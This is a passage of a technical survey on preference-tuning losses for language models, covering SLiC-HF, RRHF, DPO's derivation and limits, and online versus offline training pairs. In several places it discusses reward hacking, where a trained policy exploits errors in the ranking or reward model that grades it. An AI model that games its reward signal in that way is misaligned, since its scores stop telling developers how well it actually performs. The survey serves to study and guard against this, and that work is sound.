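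Longer summaries can win comparisons because they contain more. Zhao and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare four summaries of each of 100 posts. The workers preferred the sample-and-rank summary 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and the summaries from the SFT model and the model with further SFT 5% each. They still rated sample-and-rank highest for quality among summaries of similar length. In a separate human evaluation, sample-and-rank did at least as well as OpenAI's PPO model.

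### Retests with other judges

The human ratings matter because the same ranking model labelled the training pairs for the best variant and graded the results. A policy that learned to exploit the ranking model's errors would score well on this test, so the 96.10% in particular may be inflated.

Liu and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiments and added a separate judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, prompted with a few worked examples to compare summaries. They also tried a variant of SLiC that applies the margin to log-likelihoods measured against the reference model. They drew their sampled pairs from 8 summaries per post and left out the later rounds of the tournament.

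| Loss | Pairs | Win rate, ranking model | Win rate, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC | Direct | 86.92% | 60.54% |
| SLiC | Sampled and ranked | 90.15% | 67.34% |
| SLiC measured against the reference model | Direct | 83.93% | 66.63% |
| SLiC measured against the reference model | Sampled and ranked | 88.04% | 68.46% |

The two judges' percentages are not directly comparable, partly because PaLM 2-L could return a tie, but their rankings of the losses are comparable, and they differ. The original loss did better according to the ranking model and worse according to PaLM 2-L, which Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. This happened even with direct training, where the ranking model did not label any of the training data. However, the ranking model was still used to select which saved version of each policy to test, and it was trained on the same human pairs, so it may share the policy's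 biases.

Both automatic judges favoured sampled pairs over direct training, but human raters did not. When raters compared summaries from three versions of the variant loss, they chose the one trained directly on human pairs 21% of the time, the one trained on ranked SFT samples 11%, and a third with more selective sampling 46%. The evidence that plain sample-and-rank beats direct training on this dataset therefore comes mostly from automatic judges.

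### RRHF and later margin losses

RRHF ("rank responses to align human feedback"), which appeared a month before SLiC-HF, is a close relative. Yuan and colleagues score each response by its average log-likelihood per token. For every two responses to a prompt, the loss includes

max(0, score(worse) − score(better)),

and there is an imitation loss on the best response. RRHF has no margin, so the correct order is enough. Dividing by length can reverse the verdict on a pair. If the chosen response at −40 has 40 tokens and the rejected one at −38 has 20, SLiC-HF assigns a loss of 3, but RRHF compares averages of −1.0 and −1.9 and finds the order already correct.

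The responses can come from any source. Yuan and colleagues typically used four samples from the model and the two responses in the dataset, and ranked them with a reward model. In one ablation, training Alpaca only to imitate the best response raised its average reward from −1.18 to −1.14, and adding the ranking loss raised it to −1.03. The trained model also ordered 61.75% of human preference pairs correctly, up from 45%, compared with 68.49% for the reward model used in training. In dialogue, human raters rated RRHF about as highly as PPO.

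A model that gets better at ranking responses does not necessarily write better ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested several openly available preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat. Most ranked fewer than 60% of human preference pairs correctly, whether or not likelihoods were adjusted for length. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while a policy stayed close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from it. The two measures can diverge because win rate depends on the texts the policy writes, while ranking accuracy is measured on given texts that it may never write.

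*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a later margin loss that drops the imitation term and applies the margin to the average log-likelihood per token, leaving the margin as the loss's only setting. With a margin of 0.4, 48% of the pairs had exceeded the margin after 200 of 467 training steps and 58% after 400, so about half of the data no longer affected the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general instructions, RePO raised a Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 24.0% to 46.7%, while the SLiC-HF loss raised it to only 26.9%. RePO makes both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap is due to dividing by length.

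In current software, the name SLiC-HF can refer to a different loss from the original. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the "hinge" option in the DPO trainer of TRL, a library for training language models:

loss = max(0, delta − beta × (change in log P(chosen) − change in log P(rejected))).

Each change is the policy's log-likelihood minus the reference model's. This version has no imitation term and needs a reference model. Suppose the reference model assigns log-likelihoods of −40 to the chosen response in the example pair and −38 to the rejected one, and training moves the policy to −39 and −43. The chosen response has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 5, a difference of 6. With a beta of 0.1 and a delta of 1, the loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training still pushes the two likelihoods apart, whereas the original loss would have stopped doing so.

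This version differs from DPO only in the function that converts the difference into a loss. Liu and colleagues compare the hinge loss to a support vector machine and DPO's loss to logistic regression. The hinge loss reaches zero at the margin, while DPO's loss approaches zero but never reaches it. The change appears to have little practical effect. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) reports that replacing DPO's loss with a hinge loss raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.2 points, or 1.35 points after controlling for length.

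## Direct preference optimization: derivation, worked example and limits

Like SLiC-HF, DPO raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, but its loss is derived from the objective that RLHF optimises. Later disputes about whether DPO matches RLHF mostly concern the assumptions in the short derivation by Rafailov and colleagues.

### From the objective to the loss

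Take a single prompt. Each possible response y has a reward r(y), a probability P(y) under the policy and a probability Pref(y) under the reference model. The objective is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

r(y) − beta × log(P(y) / Pref(y)).

Dividing by −beta turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then leaves the average of

log(P(y) / (Pref(y) × e^(r(y)/beta))).

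This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the values of that expression don't add up to 1 over all responses. Their sum is called the partition function, Z. Dividing each value by Z gives a proper distribution, P*, and the quantity to minimise becomes

KL divergence of P from P* − log Z.

Z depends on the rewards and the reference model but not on the policy, so training can only reduce the KL divergence, which is smallest when P equals P*. The best policy is therefore P* itself:

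P*(y) = Pref(y) × e^(r(y)/beta) / Z.

In the earlier example with two responses, A had a reward of 1, B had a reward of 0, and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5. With a beta of 1, Z is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.86, and the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73. The objective is then 0.62, just above its value of 0.61 when A had a probability of 0.80. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.99995.

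This formula was known before DPO, but it is of little direct use because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^188 different responses of 40 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = beta × log(P*(y) / Pref(y)) + beta × log Z.

Z is still there, but the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels:

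r(chosen) − r(rejected) = beta × [log(P*(chosen) / Pref(chosen)) − log(P*(rejected) / Pref(rejected))].

The last step puts this difference into the reward model's loss and replaces P* with the policy in training:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (change in log P(chosen) − change in log P(rejected))).

Each change is the response's log-likelihood under the policy minus its log-likelihood under the reference model, as in the hinge version of SLiC-HF. Beta times the change is the response's implicit reward. Training with this loss fits a reward model defined by the policy's own log-ratios, so no separate step is needed to optimise the policy.

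Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing a free score with a log-ratio doesn't restrict which rewards DPO can learn. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Within each family of rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has a Z of 1 and equals beta times a log-ratio. In the two-response example with a beta of 1, the implicit rewards are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, which are the original rewards minus 0.62, so the gap between them is still 1. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and that the policy can represent any distribution.

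### The gradient and a worked pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−beta × weight × (gradient of log P(chosen) − gradient of log P(rejected)),

where

weight = sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen).

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The weight scales the step and equals the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if it is lower by 2. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

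The pair from the SLiC-HF example shows the difference between the two losses. The update widened the gap between the pair's log-likelihoods by 6. With the starting model as the reference model and a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards therefore differ by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

| | Chosen | Rejected | SLiC-HF loss, delta = 1 | DPO loss, beta = 0.1 | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 3 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
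| After the update | −39 | −43 | 0 | 0.437 | 0.354 |

The original SLiC-HF loss no longer acts on this pair, but DPO still pushes the two likelihoods apart with about 70% of its initial force. For the weight to fall to 0.05, the difference between the changes would have to reach about 29, which would multiply the initial odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about six trillion. A larger beta lowers the weight much sooner. With a beta of 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for TL;DR summaries, the same update would already have reduced the weight to 0.047.

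Like the SLiC-HF calibration loss, DPO's loss ignores the absolute level of the likelihoods, so −60 and −64 would also give 0.437.

The weight also keeps the policy from degenerating. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without any such weight. On TL;DR posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit. A log-likelihood has no lower bound, so this loss always rewards making the rejected responses even less likely. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to favour the chosen response in each pair. However, a mislabelled pair keeps a high weight until the policy fits the wrong label, whereas the hinge loss weights every pair short of the margin equally. This effect is limited because no DPO weight can exceed 1, twice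 its starting value.

### A test with a known reward

The true reward behind human preferences is unknown, which makes it hard to measure how well DPO optimises the RLHF objective in practice. Rafailov and colleagues therefore began with a task whose true reward they knew. The policy had to continue a film review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. They then used the classifier's scores to order all six pairs among the four continuations, which gave 150,000 preference pairs.

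A policy can usually gain reward by drifting further from the reference model, so comparing rewards alone would favour whichever method drifted most. The experiment therefore measured both average true reward (the classifier's score) and KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. It covered 22 training runs at different strengths of regularisation, with betas from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and target KL divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO. DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence, ahead of PPO with a learned reward model and even PPO with direct access to the classifier's scores.

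Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute DPO's lead over PPO in this test to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. A weak reward model cannot explain the runs that used the true reward. PPO must have fallen short in the optimisation in those runs, which is plausible given how much its results depend on implementation details. The conditions also suited DPO, because the pairs came from the reference model, the labels had no noise, and the task was simple. The test is good evidence that DPO can optimise the shared objective efficiently, but weaker evidence of how well a carefully tuned PPO would do.

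### Conditions for equivalence

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can represent any distribution. The compared pairs must also cover the responses that matter, since comparing two responses provides no direct information about others. Real training only partly meets these conditions, and the consequences depend on which condition fails.

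The Bradley–Terry rule causes problems when preferences are certain or look certain. If everyone prefers one response to another, the rule can fit this only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of beta, so the KL penalty no longer affects that pair. Small samples often make preferences look certain when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer a response, a sample of three judges will all pick it about half the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks certain.

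In the worked example, suppose 100 judges had compared the two responses and 80 had picked the chosen one. The average DPO loss over their labels is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With a beta of 0.1, the loss would reach that minimum when the changes in the two responses' log-likelihoods differed by 13.9. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as this difference grows.

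A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem because it minimises the same kind of loss. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that, in practice, developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. Its score gaps stay finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can keep the policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection. Stopping training early can partly replace it, but the result then depends on when training stops as well as on beta.

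Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition, on the reference model. From the formula for the best policy,

log-likelihood gap under P* = log-likelihood gap under the reference model + reward gap / beta.

The reference model in the worked example favours the rejected response, so it starts with a gap of −2. Suppose the true reward gap is 1.5, so that most people prefer the chosen response. With a beta of 1, the best policy has a gap of −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and is still 1.6 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues conclude that in such cases DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives.

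That conclusion seems too strong. The RLHF objective has its optimum at −0.5, and so does DPO's loss, given enough labels for the pair. The derivation doesn't require the best policy to favour the chosen response. The example is a better argument against the shared objective, or against such a large beta, than against the equivalence. It does show that a falling DPO loss is a poor sign of correct ranking. With a beta of 0.1, moving the pair's log-probabilities from −40 and −38 to −39.5 and −38.5 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.644, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. This may partly explain why preference-tuned models still rank many pairs wrongly, as Chen and colleagues found.

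### Responses outside the pairs

Xu and colleagues examine what happens to responses that appear in no preference pair. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that every policy RLHF can reach by perfectly optimising a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. The first part follows from the derivation, because every reward function defines a best policy, every policy defines an implicit reward, and the reward model's loss and the DPO loss have the same minimum. So if RLHF can produce a policy that exploits errors in the reward model, DPO can produce the same policy.

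For the second half, they give a counterexample with three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0, and the only preference pair has A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. The DPO loss is as low as possible whenever B has a probability of 0, so a policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes the loss. RLHF could not produce this policy, because any nonzero probability for C would make the KL divergence infinite.

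This result depends heavily on the reference model giving C a probability of zero. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, and Rafailov and colleagues' proof assumes this. The table shows what changes if the reference model gives C a probability of 0.02.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (in no pair) | DPO loss, beta = 0.1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0 |
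| Cautious policy | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.490 | 0.62 |
| Runaway policy | 0.097 | 0.001 | 0.902 | 0.490 | 3.27 |

Both policies are 97 times as likely to write A as B, so they have the same DPO loss. The loss doesn't favour the cautious policy, even though the runaway one nearly always writes a response that nobody has judged. The danger in the counterexample therefore doesn't depend on the zero.

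RLHF is not immune to this problem. When the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.02, the runaway policy is the exact RLHF optimum for a reward model that scores A at 0.46, B at 0 and C at 1.00. The cautious policy is the optimum if C's score is 0.39 and the other two are unchanged. Both sets of scores fit the one recorded choice equally well, because that choice was between A and B. If the reward model can give C any score, RLHF can reach every policy with a given DPO loss, just as DPO can.

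In practice, the two methods still treat C differently. In RLHF, the policy samples C during training, a reward model trained on other pairs scores it, and the KL penalty applies to it directly. If C is a poor response and the reward model gives it a low score, its probability falls. In DPO, C's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on other responses, so the change depends on how the network generalises and may or may not be harmless.

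Xu and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with eight prompts, eight responses per prompt and preference pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some uncovered responses, but PPO still learned the optimal policy. They credit this to the KL penalty on PPO's samples. An experiment this small can show that the failure occurs, but not how often it occurs in a language model.

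Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. Under these assumptions, any policy that gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero minimises the DPO loss, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that never appear in the data. Beta affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not whether the policy minimises the loss. The assumptions are extreme, though Fisch and colleagues point out that training a model with billions of parameters on one label per pair is not very far from them.

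DPO's theoretical guarantees reflect the same weakness. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the guarantees for standard DPO require data that cover what every candidate policy might write. Some variants, such as DPO with an added imitation loss, need data that cover only a single good policy, which are much easier to provide. Experiments on real preference data also show that DPO performs worse when the responses in the preference pairs differ from the policy's own.

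### When the policy is too small

The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent P*, whatever distribution that is. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some distributions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that when the model can't represent the best policy, DPO picks the policy whose implicit rewards best reproduce the observed choices, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. These weights matter only when no policy the model can represent reproduces all the choices exactly, because the policy must then get some comparisons wrong and the weights determine which.

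Their example has three responses, best, good and poor, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, theta, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−theta) for the best response, e^theta for the good one and 1 for the poor one. Raising the good response's probability therefore always lowers the best one's. Training starts at theta = 0, where all three are equally likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between good and poor. The true reward gap for this pair is 1, and DPO matches it by setting theta to about 1/beta. The table gives the results for beta = 1, next to the policy RLHF would reach with the same single parameter and the true rewards.

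| | True reward | Start | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Good | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Poor | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has fitted the common comparison correctly but made the policy worse than it was at the start. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the data is unlimited and the optimisation is exact, so none of the problems described earlier caused this. If most of the comparisons had been between best and good, DPO would have moved theta in the right direction.

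RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot fail in this way. The starting policy has a KL divergence of zero, so its value on the objective is its average reward. The policy that maximises the objective has at least that value, and the KL penalty can only lower a policy's value, so its average reward is at least as high as the starting policy's. The RLHF objective measures the average reward of what a policy writes, while the DPO objective measures how well the policy predicts the recorded choices. The two criteria agree when the policy is flexible enough and can conflict when it isn't.

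Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a penalty restricts them to changes that would not alter the RLHF solution. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When training and test questions came from the same set, the gap was smaller, with accuracy of 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. These gains are large, but they may come partly from other effects of the extra numbers, such as accounting for label noise. The main comparison includes no RLHF run, so it doesn't show that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution at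 this scale.

### When the reward model is too small

The guarantee for RLHF depends on an accurate reward model, but the reward model is also a network of limited size. Shi and colleagues consider every combination, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They compare the final policies by true reward minus beta times the KL divergence.

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot represent the optimum |
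|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | RLHF and DPO do equally well | RLHF does at least as well, sometimes better |
| Reward model cannot represent the true reward | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can do better |

DPO outperforms RLHF when the reward model is too small but the policy is not. RLHF trains the policy on the reward model's output, so the policy cannot recover any preference information the reward model failed to capture. DPO fits the policy to the preferences directly and can still reach the optimum. When both models are too small but can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and standard DPO perform equally well. In that case, an online version of DPO, which samples new pairs during training, can outperform both. However, online DPO cannot match RLHF when only the policy is too small.

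Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing RLHF with online DPO on GPT-2-large, averaging over three runs. An existing harmlessness model supplied the true rewards. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and DPO did better with the weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weakened, which they attributed to a particularly weak reward model. The experiment confirms the direction of the effects in a setting built to produce them, but it doesn't show which case describes a typical project.

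Model sizes alone don't settle that question, because the policy has a harder task than the reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, so to match the optimum, its probabilities for each token must depend on the rewards of all the ways the response might continue and on how likely the reference model makes each of them. This can be complicated even when the reward is simple, so a reward model can be adequate at a size where a policy would not be. The policy in OpenAI's InstructGPT work was much larger than the reward model (175 billion parameters against 6 billion), but for this reason it may not be an example of the case that favours DPO.

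The same argument applies to the amount of data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only k of d features. Reward learning can exploit this simplicity, and with n pairs its squared error is at most on the order of

k × log(d) / n,

while the error of DPO's implicit reward is on the order of d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first expression is 69/n and the second 1,000/n, a difference of about 14 times before constants. However, the better rate requires searching through combinations of features, which is impractical for large problems. For a method that runs efficiently, the proven limit on the error falls only with the square root of n, and at the sample sizes where the lower limit for DPO holds, it is no better than DPO's. The theorem is therefore weaker support for practical RLHF than the headline rates suggest.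 The experiments are more direct. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, a GPT-2-large reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, especially when pairs were few.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already found that data requirements depend on model size in a simpler setting, where both the reward and the logarithm of the policy's probabilities are built from weighted sums of features. With a suitable beta, the number of preference pairs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of reward features for RLHF and the number of policy features for DPO. If the policy has four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about four times as many pairs as RLHF.

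They also agree in their analysis that DPO has the advantage when the reward model cannot represent the true reward. More data cannot remove the resulting error in RLHF, while lowering beta reduces the corresponding error in DPO. But lowering beta also increases DPO's error from limited data, which is proportional to 1/(beta × n), where n is the number of preference pairs. Halving beta therefore requires twice as many pairs to keep that error the same.

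## Choosing the pairs: a fixed dataset or fresh samples

A developer using a direct loss has to decide where the responses in the preference pairs come from. DPO does not directly control responses that appear in no pair, as the example of the runaway policy showed. Sampling new responses from the policy lets the loss act on the responses the policy actually produces. But someone or something must then judge them, which sacrifices some of the simplicity that makes direct training attractive.

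### The options, from cheapest to most expensive

The option that requires the fewest resources is to train on an existing dataset of pairs that other models wrote and people have already labelled. This needs no reward model and no text generation. It therefore makes preference training easier to experiment with, which Lambert considers the most important effect of DPO and its relatives.

The developer can first fine-tune the starting model on the dataset's own responses, which requires an extra SFT run but still no judge. Rafailov and colleagues did this with the chosen replies in the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The starting model then writes more like the models that generated the dataset's responses.

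The developer can instead sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model and have people or a model compare them. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out that generating text is cheap and human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to generate far more responses than annotators will label. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 possible pairs. Their method sends annotators only the pairs that are most informative about the parameters that matter for the final policy. In DPO experiments on film reviews and on the Helpful and Harmless data, it made better use of a given number of labels than the usual ways of choosing pairs.

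Samples from the starting model resemble what the policy writes at the beginning of training, but not what it will write at the end. Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling to get closer to the final policy without training it first:

1. Train a ranking model on the human pairs, and score any response by how likely the ranking model thinks it is to beat a fixed baseline response.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model.
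3. Go through the candidates and accept each with probability e^((score − highest remaining score)/beta), until there are 8.
4. Pair up the accepted responses, let the ranking model label the pairs, and train on them with a direct loss.

Liu and colleagues set beta to 0.5, which gives a response that scores 0.5 below the best remaining candidate a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 1.5 below a 5% chance. The candidates come from the starting model and the chance of acceptance grows with e^(score/beta), so the accepted responses roughly follow the formula for the best policy in the derivation of DPO. The more a developer trusts the ranking model, the lower they can set beta. Near zero, only the top-scoring responses are accepted, including any that the ranking model scored too high by mistake. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, human raters most often chose the summaries produced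 with this selective sampling.

In iterative DPO, the developer trains on one batch of pairs, samples several responses per prompt from the new policy, has a judge pick the best and the worst, and repeats the cycle with these new pairs. Online DPO generates new pairs at every training step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version that Guo and colleagues call online AI feedback. The current policy generates two responses, another language model picks the better one, and the policy is updated using the loss of DPO, SLiC or a similar method.

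| Source of the pairs | When the model being trained writes responses | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset, with or without SFT on it first | Never | People, in advance |
| Samples from the starting model | Once, before training | People or a model |
| Rejection sampling | Once, before training | A ranking model |
| Iterative DPO | Before every round | Usually a model |
| Online DPO | At every step | A model |

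People could label every round of iterative DPO, but this is slow and expensive, so a model usually does it. A general-purpose language model can serve as the judge, which removes the need to train a reward model, though the judge still has to be run. Online DPO with a reward model has nearly all the parts of PPO, but it avoids the value network and the division of credit among tokens.

### Mismatched pairs on a safety dataset

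Xu and colleagues tried several of these options on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as chosen if both responses were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's general instruction data, so its outputs differed from those of the models that generated SafeRLHF's responses. They scored the results with the dataset's official evaluation models, which they hadn't used in training, and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

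| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness relative to Beaver |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca data only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on fresh samples, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on fresh samples, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
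| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| SFT on the safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points without any judge. PPO hardly needed that step to become safe, probably because it trains on its own samples whichever model it starts from. The rounds of DPO started from this fine-tuned model and used a learned reward model to label the new samples. They therefore changed the source of both the responses and the labels, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

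After four rounds, DPO matched PPO on safety but was far less helpful. The gap is 7.43 points against the PPO run that had the same extra fine-tuning, which is the fairest comparison. Fresh samples can't explain this gap, since both methods had them. The filtered runs suggest that the content of the pairs also matters. On fixed data, DPO scored +2.46 on helpfulness when Xu and colleagues dropped the pairs of two unsafe responses, higher than PPO from the Alpaca model. When they also dropped the pairs of two safe responses, they removed the only pairs labelled for helpfulness, and DPO became safer but much less helpful.

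### One loss, offline and online

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for offline and online training. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss that pulls the gap between the two responses towards a set target instead of widening it indefinitely. The offline runs trained on a fixed set of pairs, while the online runs used pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on that same fixed set.

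An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judges, relabelled the original pairs and judged the final comparisons against a fixed baseline policy. The policy and the preference model used in online training each had 770 million parameters. The four tasks were TL;DR summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and user comparisons from the Chat Arena website.

Tang and colleagues compared the runs at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, for the same reason as Rafailov and colleagues in their film review test. In both kinds of training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. At a given KL divergence the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four tasks, with the largest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness. This was despite a search over learning rates, regularisation and training length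 for the offline runs, while the online runs used one fixed configuration. However, online training used more computation, which a comparison at equal KL divergence does not account for.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. One was that online training covers a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them as a fixed dataset. The offline policy was trained on the same responses and labels but improved little, except on the Chat Arena data, where it came close to the online result.

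Better responses did not help either. The offline policy was only slightly better than the SFT model after training on pairs generated entirely by the finished online policy and labeled by the 11-billion-parameter model. This is probably because such pairs teach the policy to distinguish two good responses when it would not yet generate either of them.

Classification accuracy didn't explain the gap either. The online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked just under 50% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate.

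Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. The gap remained on two of the three tasks they reported, but on the Chat Arena data the offline version did as well or slightly better. Larger policies, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly without closing it. Coverage mattered somewhat more in these tests. Training on the shuffled online data matched online training under the imitation loss, and came closer to it as the models grew. The conclusion that coverage isn't the cause therefore holds best for small models trained with a contrastive loss, which compares the two responses in a pair.

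Offline training worked better with data close to the starting model. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online policy gave better results than pairs from two later policies. The original dataset was also hard to improve on. The SFT model had been trained to imitate both responses in each of that dataset's pairs, so they already resembled its outputs. These offline runs therefore began without the mismatch in the SafeRLHF experiment, but they had no fresh samples from the policy as it changed.

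### Why fresh samples help when the labels are old

The online advantage is surprising because the fresh samples contain no new human judgements. The preference model that labels them was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a result from information theory to show that passing data through a reward model can lose information about human preferences but cannot add any, and that sampling from the policy cannot add any either. Like the earlier equivalence proofs for DPO, the paper also shows that online and offline training reach the same policy under ideal conditions.

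In their experiments, they nevertheless found a gap. They trained Pythia models on the TL;DR comparisons and used DPO for both versions, with the same settings and number of steps. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For the fresh version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the fresh version beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data. Training on a round of fresh samples also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human preference labels.

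Their explanation is that judging summaries is easier to learn than writing them. If the reward model tends to learn a simple reward function, the second stage of RLHF only has to find a policy that is best for some simple reward. DPO searches the much larger set of all policies that could fit the pairs, so it has more room for error with the same number of labels. This explanation is close to Shi and colleagues' argument that a reward with few relevant features takes fewer pairs to learn, but it applies even when both models are the same size.

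Swamy and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the task has this property. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good as one of the same size at picking the best of several summaries, so judging doesn't seem to need the policy's full capacity. They also tested whether fresh samples still helped when judging was no easier than writing. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and fresh samples gained only about one percentage point over offline DPO. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference. Fresh samples gained nothing in this test, where a model that can predict the score has in effect memorised the reference and could write it out.

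These results fit the explanation well, though both tests also changed the task in other ways. For example, two words leave little room for one summary to be much better than another. Swamy and colleagues had more direct evidence against some rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for fresh samples hardly raised the win rate, so the benefit probably doesn't come from extra samples making the optimisation easier. Another round after offline DPO also still helped when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, which is evidence against the idea that reward models merely benefit more from varied data.

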